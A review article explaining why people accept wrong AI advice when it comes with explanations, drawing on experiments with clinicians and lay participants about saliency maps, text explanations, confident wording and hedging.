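# Overreliance on AI explanations in safety-critical work

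## What is overreliance on an AI explanation, and how is it measured?

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's advice when the advice is wrong. It matters most in safety-critical work, where an error can cause death, injury or serious damage. Many systems that advise doctors, operators and patients also explain their advice, partly in the hope that the explanations will help people catch mistakes. But an explanation can also make a mistake easier to accept. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed 85 doctors and medical students chest X-rays, each with a finding from an AI. For one patient, the AI wrongly reported alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lung). Radiologists rated the accompanying explanations highly for medical accuracy, and the explanations misled participants into agreeing with the AI.

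Agreeing with that finding was overreliance. Experiments measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people follow. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces concern about overreliance to a 1997 paper on automation by Parasuraman and Riley, who called overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse".

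Overreliance on an AI explanation occurs when a person takes the stated reasons as evidence that the advice is right, and so accepts wrong advice they would otherwise have rejected. The term is shorthand, since the person is strictly relying on the advice rather than its explanation. To detect overreliance of this kind, an experimenter has to know how people respond to the same advice without the explanation.

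Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other evidence, including one's own observation. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) defines two kinds of error that it can cause among clinicians. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a radiologist overlooks a nodule that the software did not mark. Explanations mainly affect errors of commission, because software that does not mark a nodule usually gives no explanation for leaving it unmarked.

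Overreliance can occur without automation bias. For example, a junior doctor who has no contrary evidence may accept an AI's wrong diagnosis because it is the best information available.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the attitude of expecting a system to help when the outcome is uncertain, whereas reliance is what a person does with its advice. A hurried clinician may follow software they distrust because checking would take too long, and another may think highly of a system but still overrule it about a patient they know well. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a machine. High trust doesn't indicate good judgement either. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

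Some researchers ask participants how willing they would be to use a system for their next decisions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of decision-support interfaces for industrial tasks, calls this "intended reliance" and distinguishes it from observed behaviour. Participants are predicting their own behaviour, and their answers don't show whether the advice they would accept is right or wrong.

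### What people see when an AI explains itself

A saliency map, the most common form of explanation in medical imaging, is a heat map showing which regions of an image most influenced the AI's answer. Feature weights are numbers showing how strongly each input, such as age, blood pressure or a word in a document, pushed the answer one way or the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes one way to get these numbers, which is to delete or mask one input at a time and record how much the answer changes. Another method, LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one on inputs similar to a single case.

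LIME's imitation of a model is only approximate. In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) discusses a project in which three neural networks sorted brain scans by stage of dementia, each with an accuracy above 82%. The brain regions that LIME marked as important overlapped only partly across the networks. A doctor viewing these maps could not tell whether the networks really used different regions or whether the approximation was inaccurate.

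Other systems show similar past cases. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged the fat content of meals from photographs, and one explanation showed four other plates that the AI had put in the same category.

A text explanation gives the reasons in ordinary language. In the X-ray experiment, these explanations came from a model that Kayser and colleagues had trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so they described location, size and certainty the way radiologists do. The model first predicted a finding and then generated a sentence to match it, so wrong findings came with matching reasons, as right ones did.

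Chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes before or with its answer. In an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), radiologists who saw a model's chain of thought diagnosed more accurately than those who saw its standard answer (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*).

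### Plausibility, faithfulness and correctness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the AI's answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) set out this distinction, which later work has widely adopted, and noted that an explanation can have either property without the other. Kayser and colleagues add explanation correctness, which is whether the explanation's claims about the case are true, regardless of what produced the answer.

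Suppose an AI diagnoses pneumonia from a mark that a portable scanner leaves in the corner of the image, because hospital staff used that scanner for the sickest patients. The accompanying explanation reads "opacity in the right lower lobe", and the image does show one. The explanation is plausible and correct, but it is unfaithful because the lobe played no part in the diagnosis. The next patient scanned on that machine will get the same diagnosis even with healthy lungs. A saliency map that highlighted the corner of the image would look absurd to a radiologist, but it would be faithful, and more useful than the text because it would reveal the fault.

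An explanation's quality can differ from the correctness of the advice it supports. In the haemorrhage case, much of what the explanations said about the image was medically accurate, but the diagnosis was wrong. For another patient in the experiment, the AI correctly identified aspiration (material breathed into the lungs) but gave poor explanations, and participants did worse than they did with no explanation.

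Each property needs a different method of measurement. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking readers and correctness by asking experts; Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate correctness from 1 to 7. Readers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because they see only the text or the map and not the computation behind it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) raises this problem for studies with human participants. The difference between explanation and computation is especially hard to see in a chain of thought. *State over Tokens* (2025) observes that a chain of thought can present a valid path to the solution without being the computation that the model performed. Faithfulness tests on language models have also found reasoning that omits factors that changed the answer.

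### The standard experiment

In the usual design, a participant decides a case alone, sees the AI's advice, then decides again. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of this sequence. The experimenter knows the right answers and makes sure some of the advice is wrong. Kayser and colleagues, who showed the advice together with the X-ray, chose their cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which researchers inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions to physicians. To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers must also present the advice without it, either to some participants or in some cases.

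The initial decision helps to establish what the advice did. A clinician who already had the wrong diagnosis in mind, and then reads the same wrong diagnosis from the AI, ends up wrong without having been swayed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore holds that nobody can infer reliance from cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, and counts overreliance only when someone abandons a right answer for a wrong one. Two ratios follow from this stricter approach, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both:

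- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person held firm.

If a clinician starts out right in 20 cases where the AI is wrong, and keeps the right answer in 12 of them, relative self-reliance is 60%. The broader definition of overreliance would also count cases where the clinician started out with the same wrong answer as the AI. Ten of the reviewed experiments used the broader definition and ten used the stricter one, so overreliance rates from different papers may not be comparable.

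One limitation of this design is that making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice is itself a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept the advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people performed best under this arrangement. In a clinic where the software's finding is on the screen when the image opens, overreliance could well be higher than a decide-first experiment would suggest. Another limitation is that the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were lay people or online crowd workers, often doing tasks with little connection to their expertise.

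### How average accuracy can hide a loss of safety

For a yes/no task, three numbers determine how often the person and the AI together reach the right answer. Let p be the AI's accuracy, r the share of right advice that the person accepts, and w the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. Then

accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − w)

The term p·r covers cases where the AI is right and the person agrees. The other term covers cases where the AI is wrong and the person rejects its advice, which in a yes/no task means giving the right answer. With more than two possible answers, the formula no longer holds exactly, because someone can reject a wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one. Overreliance in the broad sense is w, and underreliance is 1 − r.

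In an invented example, the AI is right in 80% of cases. Adding an explanation makes people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong, so r rises from 0.85 to 0.92 and w from 0.40 to 0.60. Harm is scored as 5 for each accepted AI error and 1 for each rejected right answer.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (r) | 85% | 92% |
| Wrong advice accepted (w) | 40% | 60% |
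| Accuracy | 80.0% | 81.6% |
| Accepted AI errors, share of all cases | 8% | 12% |
| Rejected right answers, share of all cases | 12% | 6.4% |
| Expected cost per case | 0.52 | 0.664 |

A hospital that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanation helped a little, because there are 16 fewer mistakes per 1,000 patients. Clinicians reject a correct AI answer for 56 fewer patients, but they accept a wrong one for 40 more. If accepting a wrong answer counts five times as much as rejecting a correct one, the weighted error per case rises from 5 × 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.52 without the explanation to 5 × 0.12 + 0.064 = 0.664 with it, an increase of more than a quarter.

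Average accuracy alone can't show whether an explanation is safe, because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. In this example, the explanation does net harm if an accepted error is more than 1.4 times as harmful as a rejected right answer (56 divided by 40). That threshold depends on how often the AI is right. If p were 0.95 and people responded to the explanation in the same way, the threshold would be 6.65, so the explanation would do more good than harm even if an accepted error were five times as harmful. Accuracy would then rise from about 84% to 89%, but the jump in w would be even harder to see in the average because wrong advice would be so rare.

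How often people agree with the AI overall is also a poor measure of overreliance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in 66.7% of cases and a person who follows it in 66.7% of cases. That person could be right every time, by overruling the AI exactly when it is wrong, or only a third of the time, by overruling it only when it is right.

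The same pattern appears in real experiments. Across all the X-rays, Kayser and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the kinds of explanation, or between having an explanation and having none. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only a text explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw a saliency map. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised average appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no sign that participants got better at catching errors. They corrected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

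### When accepting wrong advice is reasonable

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines a weakness in the usual definition of overreliance. Because every accepted error counts as overreliance, a decision is judged by its outcome, even if it was sensible when it was made. A person who knows that an AI is right 95% of the time, and has no better information about the case, should follow it, although this will turn out badly one time in twenty.

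The same results can also suggest both underreliance and overreliance. When people using an AI are less accurate than the AI alone, they seem to follow it too little. But researchers who count the errors have found that most of the lost accuracy comes from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that people follow the AI too much.

Guo and colleagues separate how often people side with the AI from how well they choose when to. Suppose a clinician and an AI disagree in 100 yes/no cases, and the AI is right in 70. A clinician who sides with the AI in 70 cases picked at random will be right in about 58, while one who sides with it in the 70 where it is right will be right in all 100. Both rely on the AI equally often, so the whole difference between them is what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. Reliance loss is the payoff lost by siding with the AI too often or too seldom.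 Because both losses are measured in payoffs, a mistake counts for less when the evidence was nearly balanced than when it clearly favoured one side.

The distinction affects the remedy. Telling people the AI's track record may correct their overall level of reliance, but it will not help them identify the particular cases in which the AI has failed. An explanation might, although Guo and colleagues note that it contains nothing a perfectly rational person could not already extract from the case and the advice. Any benefit must therefore come from making that information easier for real people to use.

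None of this changes the harm to a patient when a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis. The count w is therefore still the natural measure of danger, even where it doesn't reflect blame well.

### Why ratings of trust and preference mislead

Asking people which explanations they trust would be much easier than measuring how well they perform with them. Buçinca and colleagues used the meal photographs to test whether the answers predict performance. In one online experiment, 183 people saw each plate with its true fat content and an explanation, and had to predict what the AI would decide. This is a proxy task, which measures whether people can predict the AI's decision and stands in for the decision the AI is supposed to support. In a separate online experiment, 102 people did the actual task of deciding whether a plate exceeded a given percentage of fat. Some had no AI, some had its recommendation,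 and some had its recommendation with an explanation. The AI was simulated, with errors built in.

One type of explanation showed four plates that the AI identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

In the proxy task, 58% of participants trusted the AI that showed similar plates more, and 62% said they would rather work with it. In the actual task, 65% trusted the AI that listed ingredients more, and 68% found it more helpful. But when the recommendation was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates and 48% of the time with the ingredients. Since this was a yes/no task, w was 37% for the similar plates and 52% for the ingredients, the explanation that most participants had trusted more in that task. When the recommendation was right, participants did about equally well with either explanation.

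One of the built-in errors suggests why the photographs worked better. The AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the churros with four plates of fries could see the mistake.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, participants who saw an explanation were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the recommendation and 46% for those who had no AI, so the results are not a case against explanations. The groups without explanations were small, at 18 and 19 people, and judging the fat in a meal is very different from reading a scan. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results. The clinicians in the X-ray experiment also gave their best ratings to text explanations, the kind they did worst with when the AI was wrong.

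Buçinca and colleagues think the preference reversed because a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a real decision can just glance at it. They then had 11 people do the actual task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task, and the researchers suspect that talking through each decision made them think harder about the explanations than people ordinarily would.

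## Why does an explanation persuade people even when it is wrong?

An explanation can make an answer more believable without adding any evidence that it is true. Psychologists described several ways this can happen long before AI systems explained their advice, mostly by studying how people respond to each other's requests and claims. Researchers have since tested whether some of these ideas apply to software, with mixed results.

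### Any reason at all

In the best-known experiment (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978, *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*), an experimenter interrupted 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which is true of anyone who wants to use a copier. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

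| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often agree automatically to a favour that comes with a reason, and that they think about the reason only when agreeing would take some effort.

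Researchers posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 Manhattan doctors. Eleven of 20 returned it when the covering letter was worded in a way the researchers considered typical of letters, compared with 6 of 19 when it wasn't. The numbers are small, but a familiar form may also make AI explanations more persuasive, such as the ones written like radiology reports in one X-ray experiment.

In the photocopier study, Langer and colleagues varied how much effort it took to say yes, so the result doesn't show that people will ignore empty reasons when a lot is at stake. Accepting an AI's advice usually takes less effort than rejecting it, even when a patient's life depends on the answer.

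The evidence is also weak. Each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people, and an experimenter who knew the hypotheses ran half the sessions. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculates in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that the empty reason's 33-point advantage over no reason for small favours has a standard error of 14 points, so the true effect could be much smaller. The estimated difference in that advantage between small and large favours is even less certain, at 33 points with a standard error of 19. With small and large favours combined, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one. These figures contradict the popular claim that any reason works as well as a good one.

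In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes tried a partial replication of Langer and colleagues' study at other copying machines. People agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two further experiments, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the original result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one their study is famous for.

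In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested how empty explanations affect trust in software. Thirty people used a mock diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

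Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. Two of the ten people without explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones.

With ten people per group, these results are only suggestive. One of the "empty" explanations also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad all said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise, rather than the empty reason, may have persuaded them. The salad also wasn't clearly wrong advice, since it suited her diet, even if it didn't suit her taste.

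Other experiments with AI found the opposite effect. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier with explanations of varying quality. Participants underestimated the system's accuracy when the explanations made little sense to a human reader. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them explanations designed to be plausible but unfaithful. Fewer of these people followed the AI than of the people given no explanation. Giving a reason therefore does not reliably persuade people, and a reason that makes little sense can reduce their trust.

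### Feeling that one understands

People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, after experiments that Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants first rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of the items worked, answered a question that depended on knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell after participants tried to explain the items, and the overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

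One proposed cause is that people mistake knowing the names of a thing's parts for knowing how the parts work together. Many AI explanations provide only the first kind of knowledge. For example, a list of the five factors that most affected a patient's risk score doesn't show how those factors combine, but a reader can easily feel that the score makes sense.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the illusion in people using AI explanations. Participants saw loan requests with an AI's estimate of the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. Coloured shading showed how far details such as education and credit history had raised or lowered the estimate. After exploring the requests, participants wrote down how they thought the AI worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their scores. They rated their understanding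 after each stage.

Forty people took part with a supervisor and 107 took part alone online. The online group's average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.33 out of 7 before they saw any explanations to 4.75 afterwards, then fell to 3.64 by the end. At that point, 72% of the online group and 63% of the supervised group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The two groups averaged 2.66 and 2.85 correct answers out of eight, respectively, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

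In the supervised group, people's ratings of their own understanding fell as soon as they tried to write an explanation, as in the original experiments. In the online group, writing made little difference, and ratings fell only when people saw their scores. People who learn that they got fewer than three of eight questions right have good reason to lower their ratings, so the online result shows that they were overconfident but not much about why.

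Chromik and colleagues measured whether people understood how the AI behaved in general, whereas a doctor usually needs to know whether it is right about one patient. They also did not ask anyone to accept or reject wrong advice. People who feel they understand an answer may see less need to check it, but the experiment didn't test that.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that the illusion of understanding may grow as AI makes answers easier to get, because people can mistake what they could look up for what they know. Believing that the source is an authority could strengthen the illusion. These are predictions rather than experimental findings.

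### Irrelevant technical detail

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which merely restates the finding. Some participants saw these explanations with an extra sentence that attributed the effect to frontal lobe brain circuitry but added nothing to the reasoning.

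The experiments involved 81 people with no training in neuroscience, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. But the novices and the students rated bad explanations higher when they contained the irrelevant sentence. The experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when the sentence was included.

Adding a sentence about neuroscience also makes an explanation longer, and the length could have accounted for the effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested this with 322 people and found that length and neuroscience each independently made explanations more satisfying. According to a summary in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people who compared explanations directly usually picked the good one, but did worse when only the bad one contained neuroscience.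 Any reference to the brain was enough to produce the effect, even without jargon.

The effect has held up, although it is modest. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. In the paper's own online experiment with 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. But when 887 students rated explanations of a single finding in class, adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2. Even some experienced academics in the online experiment gave high ratings to explanations that only restated the finding.

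A medical equivalent would be an AI that supports a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia with a correct but irrelevant remark about the size of the heart. If the neuroscience results carry over, the remark would impress a patient more easily than a radiologist. A doctor outside their specialty might be in between.

Participants in the neuroscience experiments, however, knew the finding was real and judged only how well the explanation accounted for it, whereas a doctor has to decide whether the diagnosis itself is right. A doctor could find a technical explanation satisfying and still reject the diagnosis.

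### Explaining a claim makes it more believable

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments showing that people become more confident that something is true after they explain how it could be true or imagine that it is. Koehler proposes that to explain a hypothesis, people must temporarily assume it is true and see how well it fits the evidence. While they do this, they frame the problem around the hypothesis, interpret evidence in terms of it and change what information they look for, which makes the alternatives seem less plausible.

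Suppose an AI labels a mole as melanoma and gives "irregular border" as a reason. The mole has a slight notch on one side, which a doctor who had not read the explanation might overlook or see as ordinary variation. To make sense of the explanation, a doctor who reads it has to look at the border as if the mole were a melanoma, and the notch becomes the irregularity that the AI mentioned. The doctor may then spend less time looking for signs of a harmless growth. If the AI had called the same mole benign because of its "regular border", the doctor could have looked at the mostly smooth edge and agreed, and a melanoma might have gone untreated.

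An explanation could greatly raise a doctor's estimate of the chance of melanoma by leading the doctor to count an uninformative feature as evidence. Suppose that, taking the AI's diagnosis into account, the doctor should put the chance at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that notches like this one are equally common in melanomas and harmless moles, so the notch should not change the estimate. If the explanation leads the doctor to treat the notch as three times as common in melanomas as in harmless moles, the odds become 3 to 4 and the doctor's estimate rises to about 43%.

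In most of the experiments behind Koehler's account, people produced explanations or imagined scenarios themselves, whereas AI users usually receive explanations. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, tested the effect of only reading an explanation. They gave 130 people claims such as that quarantines ended the Black Death. Half the participants also read explanations. The one for the quarantine claim was that people avoided the infected and stayed at home, and that the rich fled to the country. Average confidence in the claims was 58.9% without explanations and 70.0% with them.

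In another experiment, 52 people read the claims as part of a conversation. The explanations raised their confidence in the claims from 51.0% to 61.7% and their rating of the speaker's reliability from 45.0% to 58.4%. The change in perceived reliability statistically accounted for about 90% of the effect on confidence, but a correlation between two ratings from the same person can't prove that one caused the other. In a later experiment that varied the speaker's reliability, explanations helped unreliable speakers more than reliable ones.

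It is reasonable to trust people more when they can explain themselves. Someone who knows nothing about plague will usually struggle to say how quarantine would have stopped it, so a good explanation is some evidence of knowledge. But this only holds if wrong claims are harder to explain than right ones. If a system writes an equally fluent explanation for every answer, the presence of an explanation doesn't help the reader tell which answers are right. The reader has to check what the explanation says. A confident tone and a good track record also make a system seem more reliable.

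People also confuse explanations with evidence. For example, the claim that welfare recipients stay on benefits because they lack job skills becomes easier to believe when someone adds that skills lead to better-paid work. This describes how the claim could be true, but it isn't evidence that recipients lack skills. Experiments in *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning* suggest that people overestimate the strength of explanations particularly when they don't know enough about the subject. A patient who reads an AI's account of how a drug could cause their symptoms is in this position, and so is a doctor faced with a rare disease.

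### Quick and careful judgement

According to dual-process accounts of persuasion, people who lack the time, ability or motivation to examine a message's content rely on surface cues, such as how long it is or whether it sounds expert. People who do examine the content are persuaded mainly by the quality of the argument. If these accounts are right, several of the effects above would be strongest in people who are judging quickly. Whether careful checking is worth the effort depends partly on how long it takes.

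*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that people often judge AI explanations quickly. Participants used data on grades, family background and tuition payments to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a choice before seeing the AI's prediction and again afterwards. The AI was right in 73% of cases. Of the 283 people in the analysis, 72 saw no explanation. The rest saw feature weights, shown as coloured highlighting to 74 people, as a bar chart to 63 and as text to 74.

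Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases. In one round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside an explanation, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

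When a doctor and an AI make the same mistake, the AI's explanation might contain the detail that reveals the error, but this is when the doctor is least likely to read the explanation. That is a safety problem, and the stricter measure of overreliance leaves these cases out.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 42.9% of the time. Text explanations were especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI:

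| Text explanations | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| No experience of AI | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Some experience of AI | 36.9% | 51.1% |

The percentages are shares of the cases in which people could have made each switch. People without AI experience gave up a correct answer almost as often as an incorrect one, so the text did little to help them tell good advice from bad. Those with experience were more sceptical and somewhat more discerning, but they rejected nearly half of the advice that would have corrected them.

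These figures come from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers ran because the original study had not gone as planned. They did not test this comparison statistically. The AI was wrong in only four of the 15 cases, so each participant had few chances to be misled. The subgroup results were also erratic. Among people with AI experience, bar charts led to more wrong switches (59.0%) than right ones (53.0%), although the charts contained the same kind of information as the text.

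Comparing text with no explanation is harder still. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text, but the plausible range was about 2 to 22. The researchers also changed the AI between rounds, so people who saw text or bar charts got advice from a different system than those who saw highlighting or nothing.

Haste alone doesn't explain these errors. Text explanations persuaded participants most, yet participants spent about four times as long on their final choice with text as with no explanation, though some of that time was spent reading. Final choices that took more than 20 seconds were right less often (66.8%) than those that took under two seconds (75.1%), probably because people spent longer on harder cases. More time with an explanation also doesn't necessarily lead to a better understanding of it. In the loan study by Chromik and colleagues, the supervised group explored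 the explanations for 9.8 minutes on average and the online group for 3.8, but their test scores differed by only a fifth of a question.

### Which of these mechanisms have researchers tested with AI?

Among these experiments, only *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* directly measured how often people gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one. It suggests that written explanations can persuade people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, but it can't show why. Inexperienced readers may have relied on surface cues, or they may have read closely and found the reasons convincing.

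Some of the evidence on empty reasons and on the feeling of understanding comes from experiments with AI explanations, but those experiments measured trust, meal choices and self-rated understanding. The evidence on irrelevant technical detail and on the effect of explaining a claim comes from older psychology research and from experiments in which the explanations came from people or had no stated source. Applying those findings to AI advice is reasonable, but it is an inference, because readers may give software more or less credit than a person for being able to explain itself.

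Eiband and colleagues suggest separating these effects by comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. A study of overreliance would also need to include some wrong advice. If people accepted as much wrong advice with an empty explanation as with a real one, the presence of a reason would be enough to account for the harm. If only real explanations led people to accept more wrong advice, something in their content would have to be the cause, and researchers could then remove the technical terms or the named features one at a time to identify it.

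Without comparisons like these, it is hard to say why text misled the clinicians in the X-ray experiment more than saliency maps did. Each text explanation gave a reason, used professional vocabulary and named something to look for in the image. Any of these could have made the wrong findings more convincing.

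## What makes an AI's explanation look infallible?

People judge advice by its reasons, but also by how confident it sounds, how much explanation comes with it and how often its source has been right. Among colleagues these are often useful guides, since a doctor who hesitates usually has grounds for doubt. But an AI can write just as confidently when it is wrong, and a good record doesn't show which case it will get wrong.

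### Confident wording and long explanations

As a language model writes, it calculates a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. Researchers can use these probabilities to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches users. In their experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. Some of the questions were trivia. Others were multiple-choice questions at high-school to professional level, which most participants lacked the expertise to answer alone.

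One test compared randomly chosen pairs of right and wrong answers to see how often people rated the right one as more likely to be correct. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher 59% or 60% of the time, while the models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations conveyed little of the information in the probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong.

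Participants were also poorly calibrated. Steyvers and colleagues sorted their estimates of the chance that an answer was right into bands, then compared the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right. If people put the chance at 90% for a group of answers and only 60% were right, the gap was 30 points. The average gap, weighted by the number of estimates in each band, was much larger for people than for the models, and on the multiple-choice questions it came mainly from overconfidence. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and the same trust would be less misplaced in a more accurate model.

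Some participants saw explanations of different lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Responses with no explanation, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with no explanation, and more confident still with a long one. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. Longer explanations also contained more reasons, so the result doesn't show that length alone raised confidence.

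Participants who saw the model's answer before answering the multiple-choice questions agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. They knew so little about the subject that they had few grounds for overruling the model.

### What hedging achieves and what it costs

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models state that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer. Each step down lowered people's confidence. The researchers then simulated a system whose wording matched its probabilities by keeping only people's estimates from cases where the two agreed. People's calibration improved, and so did their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers didn't become more accurate, probably because they couldn't replace a doubtful answer with a better one, whereas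 a doctor could order another test.

Instructing a model to sound unsure can also introduce errors. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When the researchers asked for a version that sounded unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people never relied on answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", but they relied on 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's".

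*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedging in AI answers to medical questions. The researchers gave 404 people eight yes/no questions that few laypeople could answer, and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from what they believed was an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so hedges appeared on right answers as often as on wrong ones.

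| Participants who answered correctly | No AI | AI, no hedging | AI, general hedging | AI, first-person hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| AI right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| AI wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |

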